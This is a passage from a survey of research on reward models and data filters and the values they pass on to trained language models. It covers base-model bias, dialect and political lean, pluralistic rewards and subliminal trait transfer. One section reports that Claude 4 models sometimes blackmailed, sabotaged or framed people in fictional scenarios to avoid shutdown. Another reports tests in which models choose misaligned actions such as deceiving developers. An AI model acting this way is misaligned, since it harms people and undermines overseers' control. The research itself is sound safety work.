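The two families differed by 0.40 to 0.43 standard deviations in how they ranked agency and communion words. If the ranks followed bell curves, a random draw from the family with the higher ranks would be higher than a random draw from the other about 61% of the time. The families differ only in degree. Among the ten highest-scoring tokens, communion words outnumbered agency words in both families, averaging five to none in Gemma-based models and 3.7 to 2.3 in Llama-based models.

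The table also gives a reason for caution about the moral-foundations results. For agency, communion and care, the model family that ranks the words higher as the best thing ranks them lower as the worst, as it should if the scores reflect approval. For authority, loyalty and sanctity, the same family ranks the words higher on both questions, so those differences may reflect a tendency to score the words highly as answers to any question.

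The researchers then looked for the same pattern in the language models underneath. Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B already differed in how likely they were to answer with agency or communion words, both before and after their training as assistants. Another test treated the difference between two language models as a reward model in its own right. If one model gives a word probability p and the other gives it probability q, then log(q/p) is, up to scale and a constant, the reward that would turn the first model into the second. This ratio can be huge for junk tokens that neither model would ever produce, so the researchers weighted it:

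score = ½ (p + q) × (log q − log p).

By this score, "freedom" was more typical of Llama than "love" was in all 21 tested pairings of a Gemma model with a Llama model. The models had between 1 and 70 billion parameters, and the gap generally grew with their size.

### How much preference data narrows the gap

Preference data is supposed to replace a base model's leanings with those of the raters. To test how far it does, Christian, Thompson and colleagues trained their own reward models from Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B, using the same settings and preference pairs for both.

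With about 77,000 pairs, the gap between the two was widest at the start of training, shrank during the first third, and then stopped shrinking. In further runs with 13,000 to 106,000 pairs from another source, more data led to a smaller gap. The source of the pairs made little difference, but the researchers estimate that mitigating the gap takes roughly 100,000 pairs or more.

Even that amount was not always enough. A reward model based on Qwen, Alibaba's model family, favoured communion even more strongly than Gemma's did, and it still differed from the other two after training on about 100,000 pairs. A striking gap also remained between two public reward models whose developers had used more than 630,000 pairs. However, their training method deliberately preserves the base model's ability to generate text, and may preserve its preferences too. The experiments covered small models and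 only one contrast between values.

A developer could recruit raters carefully and still end up with a selector that partly reflects the base model's pretraining data. Christian, Thompson and colleagues conclude that choosing a base model is a choice about values as well as performance. They also expect pretraining filters to affect these values, though they did not test this by varying the pretraining data.

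More preference data does not correct biases that the raters share. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, a mathematical analysis from 2026, shows that if raters systematically favour responses that agree with the user, the learned reward does too, even with unlimited data and a perfectly flexible reward model. For example, if 60% of raters choose the agreeable response, the Bradley–Terry formula gives it a lead of 0.41 points, and further data from the same raters would only measure that lead more precisely.

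### Whose opinions score highest

*Reward Model Perspectives* (Elle, 2025) compares the scores of seven open reward models with people's survey answers. The main source was 493 questions from the Pew Research Center, a US polling organisation, with answers broken down into 60 social groups. Elle used each model to score every answer option, then converted the scores into percentages with the Bradley–Terry formula, extended to more than two options. The closer these percentages are to a group's answers, the higher the model's alignment with that group, on a scale from 0 to 1.

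Overall alignment depended mainly on the model. In a second dataset of human feedback, it ranged from 0.73 to 0.93 for respondents as a whole. The ranking of groups was more stable, with an average correlation of 0.67 between models. The models aligned best with people from the American South with less formal education. People with incomes below $30,000 also ranked high, while some religious groups and people at the political extremes ranked low.

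Part of this order could come from the way Elle measured alignment. Suppose a question has two answers and a reward model scores them only 0.1 points apart. The formula converts those scores to 52.5% and 47.5%. A group that splits 55–45 then has an alignment of 0.975, and a group that splits 90–10 has an alignment of 0.625, even if both groups prefer the same answer as the model. Nearly equal scores therefore produce higher alignment with groups whose members disagree. Best-of-n selection picks the top-scoring answer however small its lead, so high alignment with a divided group doesn't mean a filter would preserve that group's range of opinion.

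Elle also tried to correct the scores by prompting. The prompt described a member of a group, told the model to answer as one, or included a survey question and answer that identified the group. The effect sizes were only 0.06 to 0.15, and most models matched the groups better without these prompts. Adding "judge this as a devout Catholic would" to an ordinary reward model's input is therefore unlikely to make it score Catholic writing fairly.

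### Dialect in paired texts

In *Rejected Dialects*, Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) tested 17 reward models on texts that differed only in dialect, a comparison that none of the audits of pretraining filters made. They took 1,843 prompts from RewardBench, each with a preferred and a rejected response, and used a program to translate all the text into African American Language by fixed rules of grammar and spelling.

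A reward model is accurate if it gives the preferred response the higher score. All 17 models were less accurate on texts translated into African American Language, by four percentage points on average, and the drop was statistically significant for 12 of them. One model correctly favoured a refusal to reveal someone's phone PIN in the original exchange, but favoured the response that revealed it when the exchange was translated.

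In a comparison of each text's two versions, all 17 models gave higher scores to White Mainstream English, with effect sizes from 0.44 to 1.03. But African American speakers with training in linguistics rated similar rule-based translations only about 3 out of 5 for naturalness, so awkward writing may explain some of the difference.

Human-written texts produced a much weaker pattern. This test paired 2,365 texts in African American Language, mostly tweets, with human-written versions in mainstream English. Only six models favoured the mainstream versions, while nine significantly favoured the African American ones and two showed no clear preference. This test is also flawed, because it scored the texts without any prompt, which is not how reward models normally work. The evidence that reward models judge African American Language less accurately is therefore stronger than the evidence that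 they consistently mark it down. In a filter, lower accuracy alone would let more of the wrong texts through.

### Political lean

Fulay, Brannon and colleagues (2024), in *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models*, used three open reward models to score 13,855 pairs of short statements, each pair containing one left-leaning and one right-leaning statement on the same topic. All three models gave left-leaning statements higher average scores. The lean was strongest on subjects such as climate change, and it reversed on taxation.

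The researchers also trained reward models using only true and false statements, with political content removed. Left-leaning statements still scored higher than right-leaning ones in 11 of 12 combinations of model and dataset, and the researchers could not find out why. GPT-3.5, an older language model, had written all the political statements. If it wrote one side's statements more convincingly, that could explain part of the gap.

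Later studies have looked mostly at language models. *The Hidden Bias* (2025) placed every model it tested in the left-wing, socially liberal quarter of the Political Compass, an online questionnaire. *On the Inevitability of Left-Leaning Political Bias in Aligned Language Models* (2025) accepts that the lean is real because so many studies have found it, but notes that many of them use weak methods, such as multiple-choice tests, and that some models lean right on certain topics. Reward models inherit some preferences from language models, so they could also inherit this political lean, but the experiments on inheritance measured agency and communion, not politics.

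In *From Constitutions to Control*, Gaebler, Isley and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when a political lean in the reward determines which responses a model learns from. They turned Anthropic's constitution for Claude into 329 criteria and used 89 of them in their experiments. A language model scored each response on every criterion, and the reward was a weighted sum of the scores. The researchers then raised the weight on conservative argument and lowered the weight on liberal argument by the same amount. They picked the response with the highest reward for each prompt and trained three language models on the selected responses.

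As the weights changed, all three models became more conservative, even on political topics not in the training data. The prompts, candidate responses and training procedure stayed the same, so the shift came from the selection of responses. The shifts were about as large as the differences among existing models. A language model rated the political lean of the answers, so the measured size of the shift depends partly on its ratings.

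Gaebler and colleagues introduced this lean on purpose and could see it in the list of weights, but an ordinary reward model has no such list. When they trained ordinary reward models on preference data with a deliberate gender bias, the models largely reproduced it. The reward with explicit criteria passed on much less, because the model could learn only from the listed behaviours.

### Moral dilemmas on which people disagree

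Language models now supply many of the ratings that reward models learn from, so the language models' moral judgments matter too. In *The Pluralistic Moral Gap*, Russo, Röttger and colleagues (2025) collected 1,618 real dilemmas from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong, along with 51,776 verdicts from other users. They had a language model rewrite the dilemmas so that the text would be less likely to match other models' training data. They then had ten language models, mostly from 2024, judge each dilemma as many times as people had.

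When nearly all the Reddit users agreed, the models' verdicts were similar to theirs. On the dilemmas that divided users most, the GPT models' share of "acceptable" verdicts differed from the human share by about 34 percentage points. Even for a panel of all ten models, the difference was about 30 points. The models often gave the same verdict almost every time, usually that the behaviour was acceptable.

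The models also gave less varied reasons than people did. The researchers sorted the values mentioned in the explanations into 60 categories. The ten most common accounted for 81.6% of mentions by models and 35.2% by people. Autonomy alone made up 22.3% of the models' mentions, compared with 5.5% of people's. Some of this difference is expected, because thousands of people wrote the human explanations and only ten models wrote the others. But if models like these rated essays on moral questions, they might overlook reasons that many people find important.

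Prompting worked much better here than it did for Elle. Russo and colleagues randomly drew a few of the values that people tend to mention for each kind of dilemma and told the models to judge by them. The average gap between the models' verdicts and people's fell from 22 to 8 points, and on the most divided dilemmas it fell from 31 to 5. The top ten values' share of mentions dropped to 51.3%. Telling a model to answer as someone of a certain age and gender had not helped, which agrees with Elle's result. The successful prompts depended on a large collection of human explanations to draw values from, and nobody has shown that the same method works on reward models.

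### Why one score cannot represent a split opinion

Suppose ten raters compare two essays on whether adult children must care for their parents. Seven prefer essay A, and three firmly prefer essay B. A well-fitted reward model would score A above B by the same margin if all ten raters were undecided and each chose A seven times out of ten. A filter that uses only the scores therefore cannot treat a firmly held minority view differently from indecision shared by all the raters.

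With three essays, one score may not even reproduce the percentages. Take three equally large groups of raters:

- the first ranks A above B above C
- the second ranks B above C above A
- the third ranks C above A above B.

Two-thirds of the raters prefer A to B, two-thirds prefer B to C, and two-thirds prefer C to A. To match the first two results, A would need a higher score than C, but the third result requires the opposite. The Bradley–Terry formula fits these results best by giving all three essays the same score, which predicts a 50–50 split for every pair. If a filter can keep only one essay, a trivial scoring error will decide which group's favourite is kept.

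### Sets of reward models

*Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues, 2025) proposes using several reward models, each with a weight. The set is calibrated if, for any two responses, the weighted share of models that prefer the first equals the share of people who do. The error for a pair is the squared difference between these shares.

Let p be the share of people who prefer A. A single reward model that always picks a winner predicts a share of either 0 or 1, so its squared error can't be lower than the smaller of p² and (1 − p)². With the ten raters above, p is 0.7 and the lowest possible error is 0.3², or 0.09. Three equally weighted models, two of which score A higher, predict a share of 0.67 and have an error of about 0.001.

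The researchers built such sets from Llama 3 8B for four datasets, training each new model mainly on the disagreements that the existing set predicted badly. On prompts held back from training, sets of two to four models had lower error than the best possible single model, and the benefit levelled off at around six. In one dataset, though, the "raters" were ten other models.

In a data filter, each reward model in the set could select its own share of the texts, so that a view held by 30% of people might supply about 30% of the examples. Averaging the scores first would bring back the original problem. Halpern and colleagues did not test their method on data selection, and they list several limits. Many different sets can fit the same preference data, so any one model need not match the outlook of a real group. Matching people's preferences between pairs of responses also doesn't guarantee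 the right mix of favourites when there are more than two responses. And on highly contested questions, they think a neutral answer may be better than one that mirrors public opinion.

### Training that keeps raters' disagreement

A simpler approach is to stop merging raters' judgments before training. In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs in Safety*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) had 1,095 people in the United States and Germany rate responses to prompts about gender. Raters disagreed on 85% of the responses. The researchers prepared the toxicity ratings in five ways and trained seven language models on each version.

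| Treatment of disagreement | Average change in toxicity |
|---|---|
| Keep every rating | −0.242 |
| Average the ratings | −0.229 |
| Take the majority's rating | −0.158 |
| Take one rater's rating | −0.146 |
| Use only unanimous ratings | −0.039 |

Keeping every rating reduced toxicity about 53% more than majority voting did. The amount of data may explain some of this, since requiring unanimity discards most of the responses. But averaging leaves one rating per response, as majority voting does, and it worked almost as well as keeping them all. This suggests the strength of the minority's objections carried useful information.

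The experiment measured toxicity, not the range of views the trained models expressed. A model could become less toxic and still give everyone the same moral advice. Ali and colleagues also trained the language models directly on preferences, without a separate reward model, so the results don't show how a filter would behave.

### From single words to whole documents

Word-level results may be poor predictors of how a filter would score value-laden data, because the filter would score whole essays and dialogues. Reward models learn from full responses, so almost nothing in their training data resembles a single word. The Gemma-based model that ranked "love" highly also preferred "miraculous" to "miracle" as the name of a thing, which suggests that grammar had little effect on its rankings. In an essay, the surrounding sentence changes a word's meaning, and an essay in praise of freedom may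 mention love often.

There is some evidence that word-level patterns extend to longer answers. Christian, Kirk and colleagues used an optimisation method to find the best and worst sequences of up to about 20 tokens, and saw similar themes. But most of these sequences were strings of emojis, code and disconnected words that no writer would produce. The studies of dialect and politics used natural sentences or full responses, so they are better guides to a filter's behaviour, but they did not test long documents.

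How much a reward model's preference for certain values affects filtering also depends on what else affects the scores. Suppose a pool contains equal numbers of essays on independence and on family duty, and a reward model scores the family essays 0.4 standard deviations higher on average. A filter that keeps the top 10% of the pool would retain 13.4% of the family essays and 6.6% of the independence essays, turning an even split into 67–33. If differences in length, clarity and style made the standard deviation of the scores four times as large, while the preference added the same number of points, the gap would shrink to 0.1 standard deviations and the split after filtering would be only 54–46.

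The effect size of 0.4 for agency and communion came from single words, which hardly vary in length or style, so the gap between real essays could be much smaller. It could also be larger if an essay repeats the favoured theme in every paragraph and the effect builds up. Scoring matched essays with a Gemma-based and a Llama-based reward model would show whether the gap is smaller or larger. To find out what a model learns from the selected texts, researchers have to train one on them, as Anthropic has done with a preference-model filter.

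## Training experiments with and without a filter

An audit shows what a filter removes, but a model might learn the same things from the text that remains. To find out, researchers train one model on the filtered data and another on the unfiltered data, then give both the same tests. This is expensive with large language models, so some of the most systematic experiments come from image recognition, where models are cheaper to train.

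### Pruning images by difficulty

Data pruning cuts a dataset down to the examples that seem most useful for training. The developer trains a preliminary model on the full dataset, uses it to score every example and deletes the examples with the lowest scores. One common score, EL2N, needs only a short training run. It measures how far the model's prediction is from the correct answer:

EL2N = √[(p₁ − y₁)² + (p₂ − y₂)² + …],

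where p₁, p₂ and so on are the probabilities that the model gives to each class, and y is 1 for the correct class and 0 for every other. Suppose a photograph shows a cat, and the possible answers are cat, dog and truck. If the model gives them 90%, 5% and 5%, the score is 0.12. If it gives them 20%, 70% and 10%, the score is 1.07. Pruning deletes the first photograph, which has little left to teach the model, and keeps the second.

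*DRoP* (Vysogorets, Ahuja and Kempe, 2024) compared EL2N with four other pruning methods and with random deletion. One of the methods, Dynamic Uncertainty, keeps the images for which the model's confidence in the right answer fluctuates most during training. It arguably gave the best average accuracy in two of the set-ups, but extremely low accuracy on the worst class. When it kept 10% of CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 equally sized classes, it deleted some classes entirely. It tended to cut most from the classes on which a model trained on all the data was already less accurate.

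Average accuracy can hide such a loss. If a model's accuracy on five of the 100 classes drops from 40% to zero, the average falls by only two points. Slightly better accuracy on the other 95 can make up for that.

Some methods did less damage. EL2N produced relatively small gaps between classes, and several methods were slightly fairer than training on the full dataset, though none made a large improvement.

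### Quotas for each class

DRoP, the researchers' own method, gives each class its own retention rate:

retention rate of class k = d × (1 − r_k) / Z,

where d is the overall retention rate, r_k is the preliminary model's accuracy on class k, and Z is the average error rate across all images. Suppose two classes are equally large, the model is 90% accurate on one and 60% on the other, and the developer wants to keep half of the images. The error rates are 10% and 40%, so Z is 25%. The method keeps 20% of the easy class and 80% of the hard one, choosing images at random within each.

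Deleting half of CIFAR-100 in this way raised accuracy on the worst class from 35.8% to 45.4% and lowered average accuracy by less than 6%. Giving hard classes more weight while training on the full dataset raised worst-class accuracy by only 5.7 points.

The researchers illustrate the trade-off with two classes whose measurements follow bell curves centred on −1 and 1, the second twice as wide as the first. With equal numbers of examples, the cut-off that makes the fewest mistakes overall misclassifies 4.8% of the narrow class and 12.1% of the wide one. With twice as many examples from the wide class, both error rates become 9.1%. The wide class's error rate therefore falls by 3 percentage points, while the average over two equally common classes rises only from about 8.5% to 9.1%.

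Choosing images at random within each class also matters. Some existing methods delete more images from easy classes, yet they rarely help the worst class. When the researchers kept those methods' class proportions but picked the images at random, results for the worst classes often improved. A developer who sets a quota for each moral tradition and fills it with the highest-scoring texts might therefore still get an unrepresentative sample of that tradition.

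### From image classes to moral views

Image classes are a limited stand-in for moral views. Every picture in CIFAR-100 has one correct label, so researchers can count a model's mistakes. They can't use accuracy to measure what a model loses if a filter removes an essay defending euthanasia, because there is no correct label for the essay.

Moral views also overlap more than image classes do. A language model can learn a good deal about a missing view from what historians and the view's opponents write, whereas a classifier that has never seen a tractor can't learn to name one. The image experiments could therefore exaggerate the loss. They could also understate it, because a model might describe a view accurately on a test but never offer it to someone who asks for advice.

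Pruning by a difficulty score such as EL2N keeps examples that the model gets wrong, while a reward model gives high scores to the kinds of responses that raters preferred. An unusual moral argument might therefore survive pruning but score below a reward model's threshold. This makes the image results poor evidence about which views a reward model would remove.

These experiments are better evidence about measurement, because the average score can be good even when a small group is lost completely, whether of pictures or essays. To apply DRoP's quotas to moral texts, a developer would need to label each text's tradition and replace r_k with another measure, such as how well a model predicts unseen texts from that tradition. Nobody appears to have tried this. The researchers did test groups that cut across the correct labels, using Waterbirds, an image collection in which most waterbirds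 appear against water and most landbirds against forest. The quotas greatly improved accuracy on the worst group. But when the researchers kept 40% of the images or fewer, average accuracy fell sharply, because the average gave most weight to the common groups that the quotas had cut.

### Quality and toxicity filters in pretraining

Longpre and colleagues ran the best-known early experiments on language models. They trained 28 models with 1.5 billion parameters each, some on versions of C4 that differed only in filtering. They filtered for quality with the classifier used for Google's PaLM and for toxicity with Perspective API. They then trained each model further on sets of questions and compared its scores with those of a model first trained on unfiltered C4.

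| Filter | Share of C4 kept | Average change | Change on questions about books |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient quality filter | 91% | +2.5% | −2.2% |
| Stricter quality filter | 73% | +1.2% | −3.5% |
| Strictest quality filter | 46% | +0.7% | −6.7% |
| Removes the highest-quality pages | 73% | −3.1% | +2.1% |
| Lenient toxicity filter | 98% | +0.2% | +0.2% |
| Stricter toxicity filter | 76% | −2.0% | −0.9% |
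| Strictest toxicity filter | 61% | −2.7% | −1.4% |
| Removes the least toxic pages | 92% | +1.7% | +3.8% |

The amount of data can't explain all of these changes, because quality and toxicity filters that each removed about a quarter of C4 had opposite effects on the average.

Quality filtering raised the average score but lowered scores on questions about books at every threshold, even though books score high on this classifier. Academic and biomedical writing scores low, yet performance on questions in those fields benefited most from the lenient filter. A low retention rate for some kind of writing in an audit therefore isn't enough to predict whether the trained model will get worse at that subject.

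Toxicity filtering made models less likely to write toxic text but also worse at recognising it. The models that recognised it best were trained on data with the least toxic pages removed. This matters for value-laden data because a model that advises people or moderates a forum has to recognise an insult or a threat. Quality filtering made models better at recognising toxic text but also more likely to write it.

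### Losses for particular groups

Two studies from 2021 examined whether filtering causes losses that affect particular groups. In *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021) trained 1.4-billion-parameter models on C4 after removing pages with high Perspective API scores. Their three thresholds kept 85%, 57% and 22% of the documents. With the strictest threshold, the chance that a model would produce at least one toxic text in 25 unprompted attempts fell from 16% to 4%.

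Reducing toxicity also made the models worse at predicting text in general, and especially text about marginalised groups and text in their dialects. Welbl and colleagues attribute this to filters removing too much harmless text, and they warn that a model can lose the ability to write about a group, even positively.

*Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices* (2021) reports that detoxification raised perplexity more on African American English and on texts that mention minority identities than on White-aligned English. The detoxified models also wrote worse continuations of text in African American English. The paper attributes both problems to biased examples in the data used to train toxicity classifiers.

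These studies connect the audits of harm filters to trained models. But the models are small and old by current standards, and they are tested on how well they predict or continue text. A model that predicts a dialect poorly may serve its speakers badly, but poor prediction doesn't show which moral views the model has lost.

### When a model benefits from bad text

In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested whether toxic text can be useful. They trained models with about a billion parameters on a fixed amount of clean text from C4, and varied the share of added posts from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for abuse, from 0% to 25% of the data. Because the amount of clean text stayed the same, any harm had to come from the added posts.

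The models wrote more toxic text as the share of 4chan posts in their training data grew, but they also got better at detecting toxicity. The researchers then steered the models by shifting their internal activity away from a direction associated with toxicity. After strong steering, models trained on some 4chan posts were less toxic than models trained on none, although the benefit reversed when the share became too large.

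They attribute this to how a model stores concepts. A model has to represent more concepts than it has dimensions, so rare concepts share space with unrelated ones. If toxicity is rare in the data, suppressing it disturbs other abilities, while more examples give toxicity a more distinct representation. It is unknown whether this also holds for a moral position, but it is a reason to doubt that removing every text in favour of a position is the best way to stop a model from endorsing it.

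### Anthropic's test of a preference-model filter

The closest real test of a reward model as a filter for value-laden data comes from Anthropic. Its Claude 4 models sometimes resorted to blackmail in fictional scenarios to avoid being shut down. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tried to correct this with further training. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved an average of 22% of the time across three kinds of scenario, which gave it a chance to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime.

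They used Claude to generate scenarios of the same kind, in which an assistant has a strong goal and an unethical way to achieve it. They then trained the model on about 10,000 transcripts that a language-model judge had checked to make sure the assistant never took the unethical option. Misbehaviour fell only to 15%, even though the training scenarios closely resembled the test.

The researchers also selected transcripts by the score of their preference model, Anthropic's term for the reward model it uses in training. This worked even less well, though they give no figure. They believe the preference model, like Claude at the time, was poor at recognising appropriate behaviour in such situations. That fits the evidence that reward models inherit preferences from their base models, but the researchers did not report which transcripts scored highly.

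Changing how the responses were written had a much larger effect.

| Training data | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|
| None of the data below | 22% |
| Transcripts that passed the judge's check | 15% |
| Responses written under instructions about ethics, then checked | about 3% |
| The same method with about three times as much text | about 1% |
| Advice to users who face ethical dilemmas | about 1% |
| The same advice without the final rewriting step | 19% |

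For the 3% result, the researchers added instructions to think carefully about ethics, oppose deception and leave final decisions to humans. They removed these instructions before training, so the model was trained only on the responses. In the original transcripts, the assistant had behaved correctly, but often without discussing the unethical option. With the instructions, it explained its ethical reasons more often. Cutting every dataset to 8,000 transcripts gave similar results, so the difference did not come from the number of examples.

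The advice dataset was the most efficient. It contained 3 million tokens, compared with 85 million for the large set of scenarios, and it put the user, rather than the AI, in the dilemma. In the final step, Claude rewrote each response to follow Anthropic's constitution more closely. Without that step, misbehaviour was 19%, close to the original rate.

A filter can only choose among the responses it receives, so if none of them explains why blackmail is wrong, changing the threshold won't add one that does. The researchers conclude that teaching the reasons for good behaviour can work better than showing the behaviour alone.

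The drop from 22% to 15% is the difference between a model trained on the filtered transcripts and one that was not trained on them. The researchers do not report results for a model trained on the unfiltered transcripts, so how much the filter contributed to the drop is unknown.

The tests also measured misconduct rather than the range of moral views a model expresses. A model could refuse every opportunity for blackmail and still give everyone the same advice about divorce. Rewriting thousands of responses to fit one constitution might narrow the range of advice, though nobody measured this. In a separate experiment, the researchers asked for documents about the constitution in a variety of tones, including critical ones. That preserves some disagreement about the constitution, but it doesn't ensure a range of views on the moral questions themselves.

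### Adding good examples

*Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) compared removing bad examples with adding good ones. The researchers trained 6.9-billion-parameter language models from scratch on about 550 billion tokens, varying only the text about AI. For some models, a blocklist removed documents that discussed AI or portrayed non-human intelligences, such as the computer HAL 9000, in a negative light. It flagged 9.3% of the main training data, and the researchers filled the gap by repeating some of the remaining text. Other models kept all the original data and also received synthetic documents, about 1% of the total, in which an AI behaved either well or badly.

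In each of the test's 4,174 situations, the model had to choose between an aligned action and a misaligned one, such as deceiving its developers. The synthetic documents covered situations like those in the questions taken from articles and similar sources, but not those in the questions taken from textbooks.

| Training data | Misaligned choices, article questions | Misaligned choices, textbook questions |
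|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45% | 40% |
| Text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Examples of bad AI behaviour added | 51% | 40% |
| Examples of good AI behaviour added | 9% | 6% |

Filtering helped, but adding good examples helped much more, and doing both was about as effective as adding examples alone. The advantage remained after the models were later trained as assistants. When prompted to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained with good examples made misaligned choices 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the unfiltered model. The model trained with good examples lost up to four points of average accuracy on general tests.

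The good examples often showed an AI considering a harmful action and explaining why it rejected it. The filtered model had seen almost no examples of an AI doing this, so Tice and colleagues think it may not have learned the relevant considerations. Their explanation resembles Anthropic's finding that reasons matter. But the experiment used a blocklist, which removed neutral and favourable discussions of AI along with the bad ones, so it doesn't show that a learned filter would perform as poorly.

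Random guessing would produce 50% misaligned choices, so the unfiltered model's 45% may partly reflect indecision. The researchers trained only one model of each kind, and choosing between two written options is much easier than acting well in a long task. The questions also define one option as correct, so a developer who added examples from one moral tradition could get a similarly good score while making every other tradition rarer in the training data.

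### Rewriting harmful text

*Safety Pretraining* scored web pages for harm from 0 to 5, rewrote harmful pages instead of deleting them, and trained models with 1.7 billion parameters on different combinations of the data. It then trained the models as assistants, trained them further on mathematics problems, which tends to weaken safety training, and measured how often they complied with harmful requests.

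| Pretraining data | Harmful requests that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Original web pages | 38.8% |
| Only pages with a harm score of 0 | 43.8% |
| Safe pages and rewritten versions of mildly harmful ones | 33.6% |
| The same, with dialogues that refuse harmful requests | 25.1% |
| The same, with moral lessons written like web articles | 20.0% |

Training only on the safest pages made the model easier to misuse, probably because it had no examples of harmful requests to learn from. *Alignment Pretraining* found that removing text helped, but it removed text about a different subject and tested a different behaviour. Deleting bad examples can therefore make a model better or worse.

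The rewriting can also remove facts and add unsupported details, which these success rates don't measure. One original page is the caption of a postcard of the 1920 lynchings in Duluth, Minnesota. It says that two of the three Black victims were still hanging and that such postcards were popular souvenirs. The rewrite turns this into a conversation in which a parent explains to a child that lynchings were hurtful and often connected to racism. The part printed in the paper doesn't mention Duluth or 1920, and it says the people were hanging from trees, which the caption doesn't.

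The new version gives a moral explanation that the caption lacks, but it replaces specific evidence with a general lesson. The other rewritten pages may keep more of their facts. For value-laden data, a developer would need to check the facts and voice of each rewrite, because turning survivors' testimony into gentle lessons could make the assistant safer but leave a less detailed record of what the survivors said.

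### Protecting unusual examples

Developers also clean preference data, and many cleaning methods treat a surprising preference as a probable mistake. *Clean First, Align Later* (Yeh and Li, 2025) compared 13 methods on four datasets. The most consistent used six reward models and deleted a pair whenever most of them gave a higher score to the response the rater had rejected. On one dataset, this raised the trained model's average score from 6.0 to 7.3, while using a single language model to select pairs for deletion raised it to 6.1.

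Some deletions were sensible, since many of the 50 flagged pairs that the researchers read from another dataset had prompts too vague for any response to answer well. But another reward model produced the average scores, and a language model made the other main comparison. If the filter and these two evaluators share a moral preference, the filter will delete raters' dissenting judgments and the evaluators will score the result as an improvement.

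*First-Order In-Context Shapley* (Song, Watson and colleagues, 2026) includes a rule to protect unusual prompts. The method finds the 15 most similar prompts for each prompt in a dataset. It then shows a language model one of these similar prompts, with the rater's choice, and measures how much this changes the probability the model assigns to the rater's choice for the original prompt. Extreme changes suggest that similar prompts have contradictory labels.

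A prompt with no close neighbours could look contradictory simply because the comparisons are irrelevant. The researchers therefore calculate a "one-of-a-kind" score:

score = 1 − (number of prompts that list this one as a neighbour) / 15.

One rule protects any prompt that scores above 0.9 from deletion. A prompt scores 0.93 if one other prompt lists it and 0.87 if two do, so a second listing removes the protection. In a collection of 160,800 preference pairs, the rule covered 1.5% of prompts, or about 2,400. It kept few faulty records, sparing only 39 of the 3,873 that a language model had confirmed as faulty.

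Outside this protected group, deleting pairs by score alone was wasteful. The language model judged 4,969 of the 8,344 deleted pairs (60%) to be consistent. Accuracy on held-out preferences still rose slightly, from 68.45% to 68.79%. Correcting reversed labels and deleting only pairs in which both responses were faulty raised it to 68.96%. Every cleaned dataset used the protection rule, so the experiment doesn't show whether a model would have lost anything without it.

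For moral views, the larger problem is that the rule protects rare questions but not rare answers. A question about an uncommon funeral custom might have no close neighbours and so stay in the data. A question about abortion has many, so a rater who disagrees with the usual answer may look like a source of errors. To protect such answers, a developer would need to know whether the rater was careless or really held a different moral view.

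### Losses in trained models and losses inferred from audits

Some losses have direct support from training experiments, while others rest on counts of removed text.

| Possible loss | Evidence from trained models | Evidence from audits |
|---|---|---|
| Recognising toxic text | Weaker after toxicity filtering | Not needed |
| Predicting African American English | Worse after detoxification, and worse with FineWeb-Edu than with FineWeb | Filters often score it low, but the dialect labels are unreliable |
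| Writing about marginalised groups | Poorer coverage in small models from 2021 | Several harm filters flag such text more often |
| Knowledge linked to an occupation or region | No direct test | Retention rates differ widely |
| First-hand testimony and informal moral advice | No direct test | Inferred from the formats that filters remove |
| Range of moral views after reward-model filtering | No direct test | Inferred from scores for words and short texts |

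A difference in retention rates doesn't always produce a noticeable loss. For example, the harm filters that Stranisci and Hardmeier rebuilt barely changed women's share of mentions. Testing whether such a change affects a model's answers requires training two models, one with the filter and one without. Ceron and colleagues found a correlation between models' political positions and their training data, which makes an effect on moral views plausible, but they did not compare models trained with and without a filter.

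An experiment could test the missing link between filtering training data and narrowing the resulting model. Researchers would collect essays from several moral traditions, have people label them, and train one model on the essays that a reward model scores highest and another on a random sample of the same size. They could then measure how well each model predicts unseen essays from every tradition, and how varied its answers are to open moral questions. Repeating the test with a reward model built on a different base model would show how much any narrowing depends on the choice of reward model.

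## Experiments in which selection passes on the selector's traits

A filter can affect a model through what it keeps as well as what it removes. Experiments since 2025 show that a filter can pass on a trait through selection alone, without adding any words of its own. This is clearest when researchers deliberately build the trait into the selector.

### Traits carried by number sequences

The experiments build on an effect called subliminal learning, which Cloud and colleagues first demonstrated in 2025. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (Hu, Koyejo and Potts, 2026) describes the usual set-up. Researchers use a system prompt (a standing instruction that precedes the conversation) to tell one language model, the teacher, to love an animal such as the owl. The teacher then continues lists of random-looking numbers. The researchers discard badly formatted lists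 and train a second model, the student, on the rest. When they ask the student for its favourite animal, it says "owl" more often than before, although its new training data contained only numbers.

The effect doesn't appear in every model. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) lists GPT-4o, the GPT-4.1 models and two small open models among those that show it, but two Llama 3 models barely changed when Hu and colleagues used the standard training method. Transfer is most consistent when teacher and student derive from the same model, and it also depends on the trait. Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) found that a system prompt passes on its trait only if its effect is close to that of a single fixed shift in the model's internal activity. A liking for owls may meet this condition more easily than a whole moral outlook.

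Teachers can also pass on traits, including values, that no prompt gave them. In *Model self identification could be subliminally transferred* (2026), OLMo-3-32B identified itself as a GPT model 70.5% of the time after training on ordinary GPT-4o responses, compared with 45.5% after training on human-written ones. In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026), teachers trained on collections of opinions labelled ordinary task data that contained no opinions about demographic groups. Students trained on those labels consistently moved towards their teacher's preferences about such groups, most strongly when the teacher's opinions concerned religion.

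In all these experiments, the teacher supplied the answers. A list of numbers can carry hundreds of bits of information about the model that wrote it, while a choice between two responses carries only one bit. A filter can therefore pass on far less information about itself with each choice.

### Choosing pairs that lean towards a trait

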